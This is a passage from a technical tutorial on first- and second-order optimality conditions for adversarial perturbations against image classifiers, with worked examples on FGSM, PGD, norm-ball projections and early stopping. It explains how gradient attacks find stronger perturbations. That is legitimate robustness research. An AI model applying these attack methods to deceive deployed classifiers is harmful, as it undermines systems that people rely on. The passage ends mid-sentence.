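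In an attack on logistic regression, the objective f = −log(1 + exp(m)), with the linear margin m(δ) = w·δ + b, is pseudoconvex but not convex. Its gradient is −σw, where σ = exp(m)/(1 + exp(m)) is positive. If ∇f(δ)·(v − δ) ≥ 0, then w·(v − δ) ≤ 0, so the margin is no larger at v than at δ, and f(v) ≥ f(δ). Every stationary perturbation is therefore a worst case.

This can fail with a third class, even if the scores are still linear. Suppose there is one pixel, the true class has score 0, and the other two have scores δ and −δ. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(δ) + exp(−δ)). Its derivative is zero at δ = 0, where the loss is smallest.

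Pseudoconvexity lacks two useful properties of convexity:

- The gap bound can fail. For x + x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, the gap at x = 0 is 1, but the function is 2 above its minimum there.
- Sums need not be pseudoconvex. Adding −x, which is convex, to x + x³ gives x³.

Mangasarian also proves that the KKT conditions are sufficient for a global minimum when the objective is pseudoconvex and the constraint functions are quasiconvex, and suggests that these may be the weakest assumptions under which this holds. *A class of nonconvex semidefinite programming* (2025) studies non-convex problems with matrix constraints in which every KKT point is globally optimal, and finds that the objective behaves like a pseudoconvex function.

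*What is invexity?* shows that, without constraints, the functions whose stationary points are all global minima are exactly the invex functions. A function f is invex if some vector η(x, u) satisfies f(x) − f(u) ≥ η(x, u)·∇f(u) for all x and u. Convex functions satisfy this with η = x − u. But η need not be a feasible direction, so the result does not carry over to constrained problems. For example, x₂ − x₁² is invex because its gradient (−2x₁, 1) is never zero. Over the unit square, (0, 0) meets the first-order condition, since the gradient there is (0, 1) and its inner product with any point y in the square is y₂ ≥ 0. But (0, 0) is not a global minimum, because the function is 0 there and −1 at (1, 0).

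### One pixel, three stationary points

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by at most 1, and the loss is

L(δ) = δ² + 0.5δ for −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

The attacker minimises f = −L, whose derivative is f′(δ) = −2δ − 0.5. (L is negative for some δ, but adding a constant would change none of the derivatives.) An interior point can be stationary only if f′ is zero, which happens at δ = −0.25. Both ends of the interval are stationary too:

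| δ | L(δ) | f′(δ) | f′(δ)(y − δ) | Role in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 2.5(1 − y) ≥ 0 | global maximum of the loss |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5(y + 1) ≥ 0 | local maximum of the loss |
| −0.25 | −0.0625 | 0 | 0 | global minimum of the loss |

The first-order condition therefore holds at the best perturbation for the attacker, at the worst one, and at the local maximum δ = −1, where the loss is a third of its largest value. It holds at δ = −1 because the loss falls as δ increases from −1, although the loss rises again after δ = −0.25.

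The sufficiency proof fails because f is concave. At δ = −1, f is −0.5 and its slope is 1.5, so the linear approximation gives 2.5 at δ = 1, but the true value is −1.5. The gap bound fails for the same reason. The gap at δ = −1 is zero, but f is 1 above its minimum there.

### What a second-order test can rule out

Second derivatives can eliminate some of these points. Near a stationary point x*, the value of f along a feasible direction p is

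f(x* + tp) ≈ f(x*) + t∇f(x*)·p + ½t²pᵀ∇²f(x*)p.

If ∇f(x*)·p is positive, the term in t dominates for small t and f rises. Curvature matters only in a flat direction, where ∇f(x*)·p = 0. At a local minimum, every flat feasible direction must satisfy

pᵀ∇²f(x*)p ≥ 0.

At δ = −0.25, f′ = 0, so the first-order condition holds. But f″ = −2, so the second-order condition for a minimum fails and this point cannot be a minimum.

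An attack may stop at δ = −0.249 instead, where f′ = −0.002. Neither direction is exactly flat there, so a test restricted to flat directions would have nothing to check and the point would pass. *A Trust Region Method for Finding Second-Order Stationarity* (Nouiehed and Razaviyayn, 2019) avoids this problem by testing all feasible directions p with ∇f(x)·p ≤ 0. At −0.249 these include the direction to the right, along which the curvature is −2.

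The test can require a lot of computation when there are many pixels. Nouiehed and Razaviyayn report that even an approximate second-order test is NP-hard under linear constraints, and attribute the difficulty to the number of inequalities. The test is much easier if every active constraint has a positive multiplier. A flat direction must then keep all of those constraints active, so the flat directions form a linear subspace, and it is enough to check the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian on that subspace.

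The shape of the budget C also matters. If linear inequalities define C, as under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, a stationary point is a local minimum whenever the curvature is strictly positive in every flat feasible direction. A curved boundary also has tangent directions that are limits of feasible directions but may leave C immediately. The University of Washington's *Simple Optimality Conditions for Constrained Optimization* proves that strictly positive curvature in all flat tangent directions guarantees a local minimum over any closed convex set. It also gives an example of a local minimum on a curved boundary where the curvature is negative in a flat tangent direction.

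A correct test has to include the curvature of the constraint as well as that of the objective. For example, let the loss be δ₁ + 0.25δ₂² with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1, and let f be the negative of the loss. The loss has its global maximum at (1, 0), where the directions (0, 1) and (0, −1) are tangent to the constraint boundary and the loss has zero slope along them. The curvature of f is −0.5 in both directions, so a test that used only this curvature would wrongly reject the point. An attacker who moves δ₂ away from zero has to reduce δ₁ to stay within budget, which lowers the loss by more than the δ₂ term raises it.

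### What a second-order test cannot rule out

Both δ = −1 and δ = 1 pass the test, so it does not distinguish between them. At each endpoint, the only feasible direction points into the interval, and f increases to first order along it. There are therefore no flat directions to check, and both points are strict local minima of f.

For a quadratic objective with linear constraints, as here, *A Study of Piecewise Linear-Quadratic Programs* (2017) states that a feasible point is a local minimum if and only if it passes the second-order necessary test. Every local minimum therefore passes the test, even if it is not global.

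Higher derivatives at δ = −1 would not show whether it is the global maximum. Suppose we changed L smoothly to the right of −0.5 so that it never rose above 0.4 there. Then δ = −1, with a loss of 0.5, would be the global maximum, but every derivative at −1 would be the same as before. Deciding whether −1 is the worst case requires information about the loss elsewhere in the interval.

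## What does the condition say about a perturbation under a given budget?

A stationary perturbation of a single pixel is either at an end of the allowed interval or at a point where the loss gradient is zero. When there are hundreds of pixels, the boundary of the feasible set is a surface, and the norm determines which points on that surface can be stationary for a given gradient.

Let g = ∇L(x + δ) be the loss gradient at the attacked input. Since f = −L, a perturbation δ in C is stationary when

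g·v ≤ g·δ for every v in C.

So no allowed perturbation has a larger inner product with g than δ does. If C is a norm ball, we can compute the largest inner product and replace all these inequalities with one equation. We first ignore the limits on pixel values.

### One equation for each norm

Hölder's inequality bounds an inner product by a product of two norms:

g·v ≤ ‖g‖q‖v‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

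The ℓq norm is the dual norm of ℓp. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Within the budget ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ε, the inner product is therefore at most ε‖g‖q, and for every g some v in the ball reaches this bound. So a perturbation within budget is stationary exactly when

g·δ = ε‖g‖q.

If g is zero, every δ satisfies this equation. Otherwise, δ must use the whole budget, because a smaller norm would make the left side smaller than the right, and it must also give equality in Hölder's inequality.

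For an ℓ∞ budget, each product gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and the sum reaches ε‖g‖₁ only if every product reaches its own limit. Hence

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) wherever gᵢ ≠ 0.

A pixel with gᵢ = 0 can take any value from −ε to ε.

For an ℓ2 budget, the inner product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is largest when δ has length ε and points along g:

δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

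Under an ℓ1 budget, each unit of change to pixel i adds at most |gᵢ| to the inner product. The attacker therefore has to use the whole budget on pixels where |gᵢ| is largest and give each change the same sign as gᵢ. If a single pixel has the largest |gᵢ|, only that pixel changes, and if several tie, any split of the budget among them is stationary.

When p lies strictly between 1 and ∞, the corresponding rule is

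δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ)(|gᵢ|/‖g‖q)^(q−1).

The exponent q − 1 is 1 for the ℓ2 norm. It falls towards 0 as p grows, so the changes approach equal size. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, concentrating the change on the largest gradient entries.

### Why these are equations to solve

The gradient g depends on δ, so δ appears on both sides of each rule. One-step attacks use similar expressions, but with the gradient at the clean image, ∇L(x), which the attacker can compute in advance. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) proves that these expressions maximise the first-order approximation of the loss around x, whose largest value is L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖q. For an ℓ∞ budget, the expression gives the sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes.

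The one-step perturbation can fail the stationarity condition. Suppose that an image has two pixels, each of which the attacker may change by at most 0.1, and that, measured from the clean image, the loss is

L(δ) = 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 30δ₁δ₂.

Its gradient is g = (2 − 30δ₂, 1 − 30δ₁). At the clean image this is (2, 1), so the one-step attack chooses (0.1, 0.1). The four corners of the budget compare as follows:

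| δ | g at the attacked input | Do the signs match? | L(δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (−1, −2) | no | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (5, −2) | yes | 0.4 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (−1, 4) | yes | 0.2 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | (5, 4) | no | −0.6 |

The one-step attack doesn't increase the loss, because both gradient entries change sign along the step. Two other corners are stationary, and one has twice the loss of the other. The point (1/30, 1/15) inside the square is also stationary, because the gradient is zero there. Checking a corner takes one gradient computation, but the set of allowed perturbations for a 784-pixel digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, so an attacker can't check them all.

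*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a point with δ = ε sign(g) as a local maximum of the loss. This is correct if every entry of g is nonzero, because every feasible direction then lowers the loss to first order. It can fail if an entry is zero. For L = δ₁ + δ₂², the gradient at the perturbation (ε, 0) is (1, 0), so the equation holds, but changing only the second pixel raises the loss.

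Under an ℓ2 budget, even a gradient without zero entries does not guarantee a local maximum, because the curvature test from the previous section still applies along the tangents to the sphere. With L = δ₁ + δ₂² and ε = 1, the loss rises from 1 at (1, 0) to 1.16 at (0.8, 0.6).

### How fast the attainable loss grows with the budget

The dual norm ‖g‖q is also the multiplier on the constraint ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. To see why it is a rate, let V(ε) be the largest loss within budget ε, and let δ* be a perturbation that reaches it. If the budget rises to ε + s, the attacker can scale δ* up by the factor 1 + s/ε. To first order this adds

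(s/ε)g·δ* = s‖g‖q

to the loss, so V rises at a rate of at least ‖g‖q. If the budget shrinks by s, the attacker can scale δ* down and lose only s‖g‖q to first order, so V falls at a rate of at most ‖g‖q. Wherever V is differentiable, both statements can hold only if

V′(ε) = ‖g‖q.

V can have a kink where the worst perturbation jumps from one part of the ball to another, and the rate increases there.

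At ε = 0, the rate at which the loss rises with the budget is the dual norm of the clean gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that a small budget raises the loss by ε‖∇L(x)‖q, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) proposes using the same quantity to compare images, on the grounds that those with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable to gradient attacks.

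The comparison is less reliable for larger budgets because the rate can change. For the one-pixel loss δ² + 0.5δ from the previous section, V(ε) = ε² + 0.5ε. Its rate of growth is 0.5 at ε = 0 and 2.5 at ε = 1. Extrapolating from the clean image predicts a gain of 0.5 at ε = 1, but the true gain is 1.5.

The dual norm depends on how the pixels share the budget. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, with multiplier |gᵢ|. Raising ε relaxes all these limits together, so the rate of gain is the sum of the multipliers, ‖g‖₁. An ℓ1 budget is a single limit shared by all pixels. The attacker puts any increase into a pixel with the largest |gᵢ|, so the rate of gain is that largest value.

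### A three-pixel example

Suppose ε = 0.1 and, for simplicity, the loss gradient is g = (3, −1, 0.5) at every δ, so that g·δ is the exact gain in loss.

Under ℓ∞, the stationary perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which gains 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. Under ℓ2, the length of g is √10.25 ≈ 3.20, so δ ≈ (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) and the gain is about 0.32. Under ℓ1, the attacker changes only the first pixel and gains 0.3.

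The ℓ∞ gain is the largest because the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains the other two. The differences are small here because one pixel dominates the gradient. If all 784 pixels of a digit had a gradient entry of size 0.01, the gain at the same ε would be 0.784 under ℓ∞, 0.028 under ℓ2 and 0.001 under ℓ1. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the related point that if a model relies on many weak features, an ℓ∞ perturbation can shift all of them in the harmful direction at once.

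### Adding the pixel range

Now suppose the clean image is (0.95, 0.6, 0.5) and every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. The first pixel, which has the largest gradient entry, can rise by only 0.05. The stationary perturbations change as follows:

| Budget, ε = 0.1 | Without the pixel range | Gain | With the pixel range | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 | (0.05, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.30 |
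| ℓ2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.32 | (0.05, −0.077, 0.039) | 0.25 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 | (0.05, −0.05, 0) | 0.20 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel still has its own interval, which the range of valid pixel values may shorten. A pixel must be at the top of its interval if its gradient entry is positive and at the bottom if the entry is negative.

Under ℓ1, the attacker changes pixels in decreasing order of |gᵢ|. The first pixel reaches white after using 0.05 of the budget, and the remaining 0.05 goes to the second, so the perturbation is no longer confined to the largest gradient entry. The gain then grows with ε at a rate of 1 instead of 3, because any further budget goes to the second pixel.

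Under ℓ2, each δᵢ equals tgᵢ, cut off at the pixel's limit, where t is the same for every pixel and large enough for the perturbation to use the whole budget. In the example, t is about 0.077. The second and third pixels change more than before because the first uses less of the budget.

Clipping the old solution would be correct under ℓ∞ but not under the other norms. Under ℓ2 it would give (0.05, −0.031, 0.016), with a gain of 0.19 instead of 0.25. Under ℓ1 it would give (0.05, 0, 0), with a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.20.

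*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) argues that established ℓ1 attacks are suboptimal because they overlook the intersection of the ℓ1 ball with the range of valid pixel values. The problem is worst for ℓ1 at the usual budgets. The paper uses ε = 12 for ℓ1 and gives 0.5 and 8/255 as the standard values for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A perturbation at a vertex of the ℓ1 ball would change a single value by 12, but the pixel range allows a change of at most 1, so an attacker has to change at least 12 values to use the whole budget.

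### Projecting onto the intersection

A stationary point is one that a gradient step followed by Euclidean projection onto the whole feasible set leaves unchanged (see the section on minima over a convex set). Liang and colleagues report that early attacks instead projected onto the norm ball first and then onto the pixel range. They prove that this gives the exact projection for ℓ∞, in either order, but not always for ℓ2. The ℓ2 result is still feasible, because clipping each entry to an interval that contains zero never lengthens a perturbation.

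For example, take two pixels with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, and let the first pixel rise by at most 0.05. The point (0.1, 0.1) lies outside the set. Three procedures bring it back to different places:

- Projecting onto the ball and then cutting off gives (0.05, 0.071), which leaves part of the budget unused.
- Cutting off and then projecting onto the ball gives (0.045, 0.089), which uses the whole budget but leaves the first pixel short of its limit.
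- The exact projection is (0.05, 0.087).

*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives the exact projections. If clipping the entries of a point a to the pixel limits brings it within budget, the clipped point is the projection. Otherwise, the ℓ2 projection divides every entry of a by 1 + λ and then clips it. The ℓ1 projection moves every entry towards zero by λ, stopping at zero, and then clips it. In both cases λ is the multiplier on the budget, and bisection finds the value that makes the result use the budget exactly. In the two-pixel example λ is about 0.155. Both entries shrink to 0.087, and clipping then reduces the first to its limit of 0.05.

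An approximate projection can make an attack settle at a point that is not stationary. Suppose the loss in the two-pixel example is δ₁ + δ₂. The worst perturbation is (0.05, 0.087), with a loss of 0.137. An attacker who repeatedly adds 0.05 to both pixels, projects onto the ball and then clips to the valid pixel range settles at about (0.05, 0.079), with a loss of 0.129. Smaller steps reduce the error, and with steps of 0.01 the second pixel settles at 0.084.

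Croce and Hein find that exact projection makes ℓ1 attacks stronger. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, compared exact and sequential projection for an ℓ1 budget with additional limits on each pixel, and attack success differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on three image datasets. Their sequential method projects onto the ℓ1 ball last, which avoids the unused budget that results from clipping last. They also reduce the step size during the attack. Either choice could explain why the difference is so small.

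### Joint global and local limits

The first-order condition still applies when a perturbation must satisfy several convex limits at once. Shirian and Vadaei keep each pixel within the pixel range, limit the average absolute change to 4/255, and give each pixel its own limit on change, which averages 12/255. The greedy rule for ℓ1 still applies, but each coordinate now stops at the first of its limits that it reaches.

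If every local limit were exactly 12/255, the total budget would be enough to change a third of the coordinates by that amount. If there were also no ties in |gᵢ| and the pixel range did not restrict the changes, a stationary perturbation would change the third with the largest |gᵢ| by 12/255 each and leave the rest unchanged. The top tenth of the coordinates by |gᵢ| would then account for 30% of the total change.

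Shirian and Vadaei measured a similar quantity. They ranked image locations by a gradient at the clean image and found that three standard attacks placed only 10.6 to 11.3% of the change in the top tenth, close to the 10% that an even spread would give. Adding a reward for changing highly ranked locations increased this share to between 19 and 30% and raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of the three attacks.

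The standard attacks may have stopped far from any stationary point. Their even spread does not prove this, because the condition uses the gradient at the attacked input, where the ranking can differ. But the higher success rate shows that they missed stronger perturbations in the same feasible set. An ℓ1 attack adapted from Croce and Hein's was even stronger in a separate comparison.

### Limits on structural similarity

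Norms can be poor measures of how visible a perturbation is. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) shows two attacked versions of the same handwritten 3. Their ℓ1 distances from the original are 10.95 and 10.88, their ℓ2 distances 2.69 and 2.67, and their ℓ∞ distances 1.0 and 0.99, yet one is almost unrecognisable and the other is easy to read.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) separates them, with scores of 0.39 and 0.58. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. In its usual form, for a single window, it is a product S₁S₂. The factor S₁ compares the mean brightness of the two images. To define S₂, let a be the original image minus its mean brightness and u the attacked image minus its own. Then

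S₂ = 1 − ‖u − a‖₂²/(‖u‖₂² + ‖a‖₂² + K),

where K is a small positive constant.

SSIM is not a concave function of the attacked image, so a lower limit on it need not define a convex set. Separate lower limits on S₁ and S₂ do. A limit on S₁ keeps the mean brightness within an interval. To see what a limit on S₂ does, require S₂ ≥ 1 − e² for a tolerance e between 0 and 1, multiply out the fraction and complete the square. With η = 1/(1 − e²), this gives

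‖u − ηa‖₂² ≤ (η² − 1)‖a‖₂² + ηe²K.

So u must lie in a ball. Since u is a linear function of the attacked image plus a constant, the allowed perturbations form a convex set. If one divides the image into patches and imposes both limits on each, the set is still convex.

Hameed and György add the constraint u·a ≥ −K/2 to restrict S₂ to the region where they know its level sets are convex. S₂ is negative wherever this constraint fails, so any positive lower limit on S₂ already implies it.

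*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya, 2021) gives the same pair of constraints, but prints the squared radius as η²‖a‖₂² where the algebra gives (η² − 1)‖a‖₂². The printed ball is too large, and contains u = 0, a uniformly grey image, whatever the tolerance. The set is convex with either radius, but a perturbation that reaches the boundary of the printed ball can violate the intended limit on S₂.

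For one handwritten digit, Pochimireddy and colleagues found that the multiplier on the S₂ constraint was about 145 times the multiplier on the brightness constraint. They therefore simplified the problem by keeping the mean brightness fixed. If r is the correct radius and g̃ is the loss gradient minus its mean, which we assume is nonzero, the stationary perturbation without pixel limits is then

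δ = (η − 1)a + r g̃/‖g̃‖₂.

The first term slightly increases the contrast of the original image, and appears because the ball is centred at ηa instead of a. The second term resembles the ℓ2 rule, with the brightness component removed from the gradient.

### A limit on the number of changed pixels

An ℓ0 budget lets the attacker change at most k pixels. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) minimise the number of changed pixels and can also limit the size of each change, because the large changes in typical sparse attacks may be easy to detect.

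The condition is weaker when the budget allows at most k changed pixels, because the set of allowed perturbations is not convex. Once k pixels have changed, the attacker can make small further changes only to those pixels. At a local maximum, each changed pixel must either have a gradient entry of zero or be at its limit in the direction of that entry. The condition does not restrict the gradient at the unchanged pixels.

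A limit on the number of changed pixels creates many local maxima, even for a linear loss. Suppose an attacker may change 10 of 784 pixels, and every pixel has a nonzero gradient entry and room to move in the direction that increases the loss. Then moving any 10 pixels to their limits in that direction gives a local maximum, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose those pixels. Over a convex set, by contrast, every local maximum of a linear loss is global.

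For a linear loss, the attacker can still find the best pixels to change by ranking them by |gᵢ| times the distance each can move. Suppose a three-pixel image is (0.95, 0.6, 0.5) with values limited to [0, 1], the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5), and the only budget is on the number of pixels changed. Changing the first, second or third pixel alone raises the loss by at most 0.15, 0.6 or 0.25 respectively. The second pixel is the best choice, although the first has the largest gradient entry.

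With a non-linear loss, the worst perturbation can violate the first-order inequality. Suppose two pixels can each rise by up to 1, only one may change, and L = 2δ₁ + δ₂ + 3δ₁δ₂. The worst perturbation is (1, 0), with a loss of 2. The gradient there is (2, 4), and its inner product is 2 with (1, 0) but 4 with the allowed perturbation (0, 1), even though the loss at (0, 1) is only 1. The gradient entry for the second pixel is large only when the first pixel is changed, and the budget does not allow both changes.

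Replacing the set with the smallest convex set that contains it restores the condition but changes the problem. If at most k coordinates may change by at most c each, the convex set consists of all δ with ‖δ‖₁ ≤ kc and every |δᵢ| ≤ c. Shirian and Vadaei's global and local limits have this form when the local limits are equal. A linear loss has the same maximum over both sets, but a non-linear loss can have a higher maximum over the convex set. In the two-pixel example, the convex set allows δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, and the loss reaches 2.33 at (2/3, 1/3), where both pixels have changed.

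### The smallest successful perturbation

In the minimum-distance problem, the set of successful perturbations is generally not convex, but the condition for a norm ball still applies to the smallest successful perturbation.

Let δ* be the smallest successful perturbation, with norm ε*. Every shorter perturbation fails, so the margin m is negative everywhere inside the ball of radius ε*. By continuity it cannot be positive on the ball's surface. The margin at δ* is therefore exactly zero, and δ* maximises the margin within budget ε*. With g now the gradient of the margin at x + δ*, and no pixel limits, it follows that

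m(x + δ*) = 0 and g·δ* = ‖δ*‖ₚ‖g‖q.

If g is nonzero, each norm gives the same pattern as before. For ℓ∞, every pixel with a nonzero gradient entry changes by the same amount. For ℓ1, only the pixels with the largest entries change. For ℓ2, δ* points along g, normal to the decision boundary, as in the earlier KKT result. A sphere growing around the clean image first touches the boundary at a point where the two surfaces share a tangent plane.

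If the margin is linear, its gradient is constant and the equations give the smallest size directly:

‖δ*‖ₚ = −m(x)/‖g‖q.

Suppose the gradient in the three-pixel example is the gradient of the margin, and the clean margin is −0.36. If we ignore the pixel range, the smallest successful perturbation has size 0.36/4.5 = 0.08 under ℓ∞, about 0.112 under ℓ2 and 0.12 under ℓ1. A budget of 0.1 is therefore enough only under ℓ∞.

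*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) applies this formula to general classifiers, using the gradient at the clean input. The result is then only an approximation and can be badly wrong. For example, the margin m(δ) = 25δ₁² + 100δ₂² − 1 has zero gradient at the clean input, so the formula gives no finite distance, although the perturbation (0, 0.1) reaches the boundary.

With the same margin, a perturbation can satisfy the equations without being the smallest. The decision boundary is an ellipse, and the ℓ2 condition holds at both (0, 0.1), a nearest point of the boundary, and (0.2, 0), a farthest point. If the successful perturbations form a convex set, as in a targeted attack on a classifier with linear scores, a perturbation that meets the first-order condition is a global minimum.

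Additional constraints can turn the perturbation away from the normal. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) minimises the ℓ2 norm for data whose features must stay consistent with one another, such as debt and income in a credit application. A smallest perturbation might not exist under a strict inequality, so the paper instead requires the classifier's score to pass the boundary by at least a small threshold, about 10⁻⁴.

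For example, let the margin be 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 1. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is (0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.447 and is normal to the boundary. If the first feature can change by at most 0.3, the smallest perturbation becomes (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and is no longer normal to the boundary. It equals 0.4 times the margin's gradient (2, 1) minus 0.5 times the gradient (1, 0) of the active feature constraint. Both multipliers are non-negative, as the KKT conditions require.

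## How do gradient attacks look for a point that meets the condition?

The equations for a stationary perturbation have δ on both sides, because the loss gradient g = ∇L(x + δ) depends on δ. Gradient attacks start from a perturbation, compute g there and use it to choose the next perturbation. They differ in how far they move with each gradient and in how they keep δ inside the feasible set C.

### One exact step

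The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step ℓ∞ attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which uses only the gradient at the clean image:

δ = ε sign(∇L(x)).

This δ solves the linearised problem exactly, but it is not necessarily stationary for the true loss. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, where L = 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 30δ₁δ₂ and ε = 0.1, δ is not stationary and the attack does not increase the loss.

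Attacks that take several gradient steps can succeed far more often than those that take one. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) ran targeted ℓ∞ attacks on undefended networks. FGSM, which takes one step, succeeded on 21.5% of 1,000 MNIST digits and 1.2% of 250 ImageNet photographs. Three iterative attacks succeeded on every image, averaging at most nine steps each.

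### Requiring the linearised attack to succeed

FGSM may leave the label unchanged. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, tried to demand a small perturbation and a wrong label at once. Let m be the margin and let g, for the moment, be the margin's gradient at the clean image. They looked for a δ with

m(x) + g·δ > 0 and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

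Both constraints are convex, so standard solvers can handle the problem, but it may have no solution. Since g·δ is at most ε‖g‖q, where ‖·‖q is the dual norm, the two constraints contradict each other whenever

ε‖g‖q < −m(x).

In the three-pixel example of the previous section, with a clean margin of −0.36 and ε = 0.1, this happens under ℓ2 and ℓ1 but not under ℓ∞.

A follow-up from the same year, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, gives two ways around this, each turning one of the constraints into an objective. The attacker can keep the budget and maximise the linearised margin, which under ℓ∞ gives the FGSM formula with the margin in place of the training loss. Alternatively, the attacker can keep the linearised success constraint and minimise ‖δ‖ₚ. This second problem has a solution whenever g is nonzero, and that solution is one step of DeepFool, an attack that repeats the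 linearisation until the label changes.

Balda and colleagues also interpreted the infeasibility result as a lower bound on the size of any adversarial perturbation, and proposed averaging −m(x)/‖g‖q over a test set to measure robustness. The formula is exact for a linear margin but can be badly wrong for a curved one, as shown in the previous section.

### The fixed points of projected gradient descent

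Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a step, projects the result onto C and repeats. Two versions go by this name. The plain version steps along the gradient,

δ ← P(δ + αg),

and the sign version moves every pixel by the same amount,

δ ← P(δ + α sign(g)).

The sign step is the steepest ascent step for the ℓ∞ norm, meaning it raises the linear approximation of the loss the most among all steps that change no pixel by more than α. Chen and colleagues prefer it to a plain gradient step for a practical reason, which is that the loss gradient is small near the clean image, so a plain step needs a large α to make progress. But with a large α, the attack soon leaves the feasible set and hardly moves after the projection.

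Repeating short steps avoids the failure of FGSM in the two-pixel example. With sign steps of 0.025 from δ = (0, 0), the attack moves to (0.05, 0.05), where the second gradient entry turns negative. The attack then reverses direction on the second pixel and, after eight steps in total, reaches the global maximum at (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.4. But when started from (−0.05, 0.05), the same attack reaches the other stationary corner, (−0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.2.

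A fixed point is a perturbation that a PGD step leaves unchanged. For plain steps, the fixed points are exactly the stationary points, for any step size and any convex set, as proved in the section on minima over a convex set.

For sign steps the same is true if C is a box, as it is for an ℓ∞ budget with or without the pixel-range constraint. Projection onto a box clips each pixel to its own interval. If gᵢ is positive, the step raises δᵢ by α, and clipping can undo this only if δᵢ is already at the top of its interval. If gᵢ is negative, δᵢ has to be at the bottom. If gᵢ is zero, the pixel does not move. The step therefore leaves δ unchanged exactly when δ meets the stationarity conditions for a box.

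The result fails for other sets, because sign(g) and g then point to different places on the boundary. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere and the budget is ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1. Plain steps settle at (0.894, 0.447), where the gain is 2.24. Sign steps settle at (0.707, 0.707), which is not stationary and where the gain is 2.12. Dividing g by its Euclidean length avoids this problem because it changes only the step size.

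### Why short plain steps converge

An attack may circle a fixed point without ever reaching it, so the result about fixed points does not guarantee convergence. For plain steps, a guarantee follows if the loss is smooth. Suppose the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, and write d for the change in δ over one step, after projection. The test for a projection gives

g·d ≥ ‖d‖₂²/α.

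Smoothness limits how far the loss can fall below its linear approximation, so

L(x + δ + d) ≥ L(x + δ) + g·d − (K/2)‖d‖₂² ≥ L(x + δ) + (1/α − K/2)‖d‖₂².

If α is below 2/K, every step that moves δ therefore raises the loss. Since the loss cannot exceed its maximum over C, the squared lengths of the steps have a finite sum, so the steps shrink to zero. Any perturbation that the sequence keeps returning close to is then a fixed point, and therefore stationary. In the unit-square example K is 2, so the bound 2/K is 1, the step size at which the iteration alternated between two corners.

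### How constant sign steps cycle

Sign steps stay the same size as the gradient shrinks. For example, with one pixel, L = −δ², a step of 0.1 and a start at δ = 0.05, the gradient is −0.1, so the attack moves to −0.05. There the gradient is +0.1, so the attack moves back. It alternates between these two points forever and never reaches the maximum at δ = 0. Plain gradient steps with α = 0.1 multiply δ by 0.8 each time and converge to 0.

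Cycles can also occur on the boundary. Let L = −(δ₁ − 2)² − (δ₂ − 0.05)², limit each pixel's change to 1, and start from zero with sign steps of 0.1. The first pixel reaches its limit in ten steps and stays there, because the loss would still rise beyond it. The second alternates between 0 and 0.1, on either side of its best value, 0.05. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, 2025) describe this pattern as typical of images that the attack cannot make the model misclassify. They found no cycles in the interior of the ball.

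In exact arithmetic, an attack that takes sign steps of constant size always ends up repeating itself. For example, with a step of ε/4 from zero and no pixel limits, each pixel's perturbation can take only nine values between −ε and ε. The number of possible perturbations is therefore finite, so the attack must eventually return to an earlier one. Each perturbation depends only on the one before it, so the attack then repeats the same sequence.

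### Stopping at the first repeat

Doldo and colleagues use this to save computation. Their version of PGD stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when a fingerprint recurs. None of the perturbations in the cycle has changed the label, so further steps cannot change it, and the attack gives the same result as a full run.

They tested twelve defended models with at most 1,000 steps per image and a step of ε/4. Robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, was identical with and without the early stop for every model. The number of steps fell by 42 to 96% for ten models. For the other two, both trained on CIFAR-100 (small colour images in 100 classes), it fell by less than 2%. Five of the twelve show the range:

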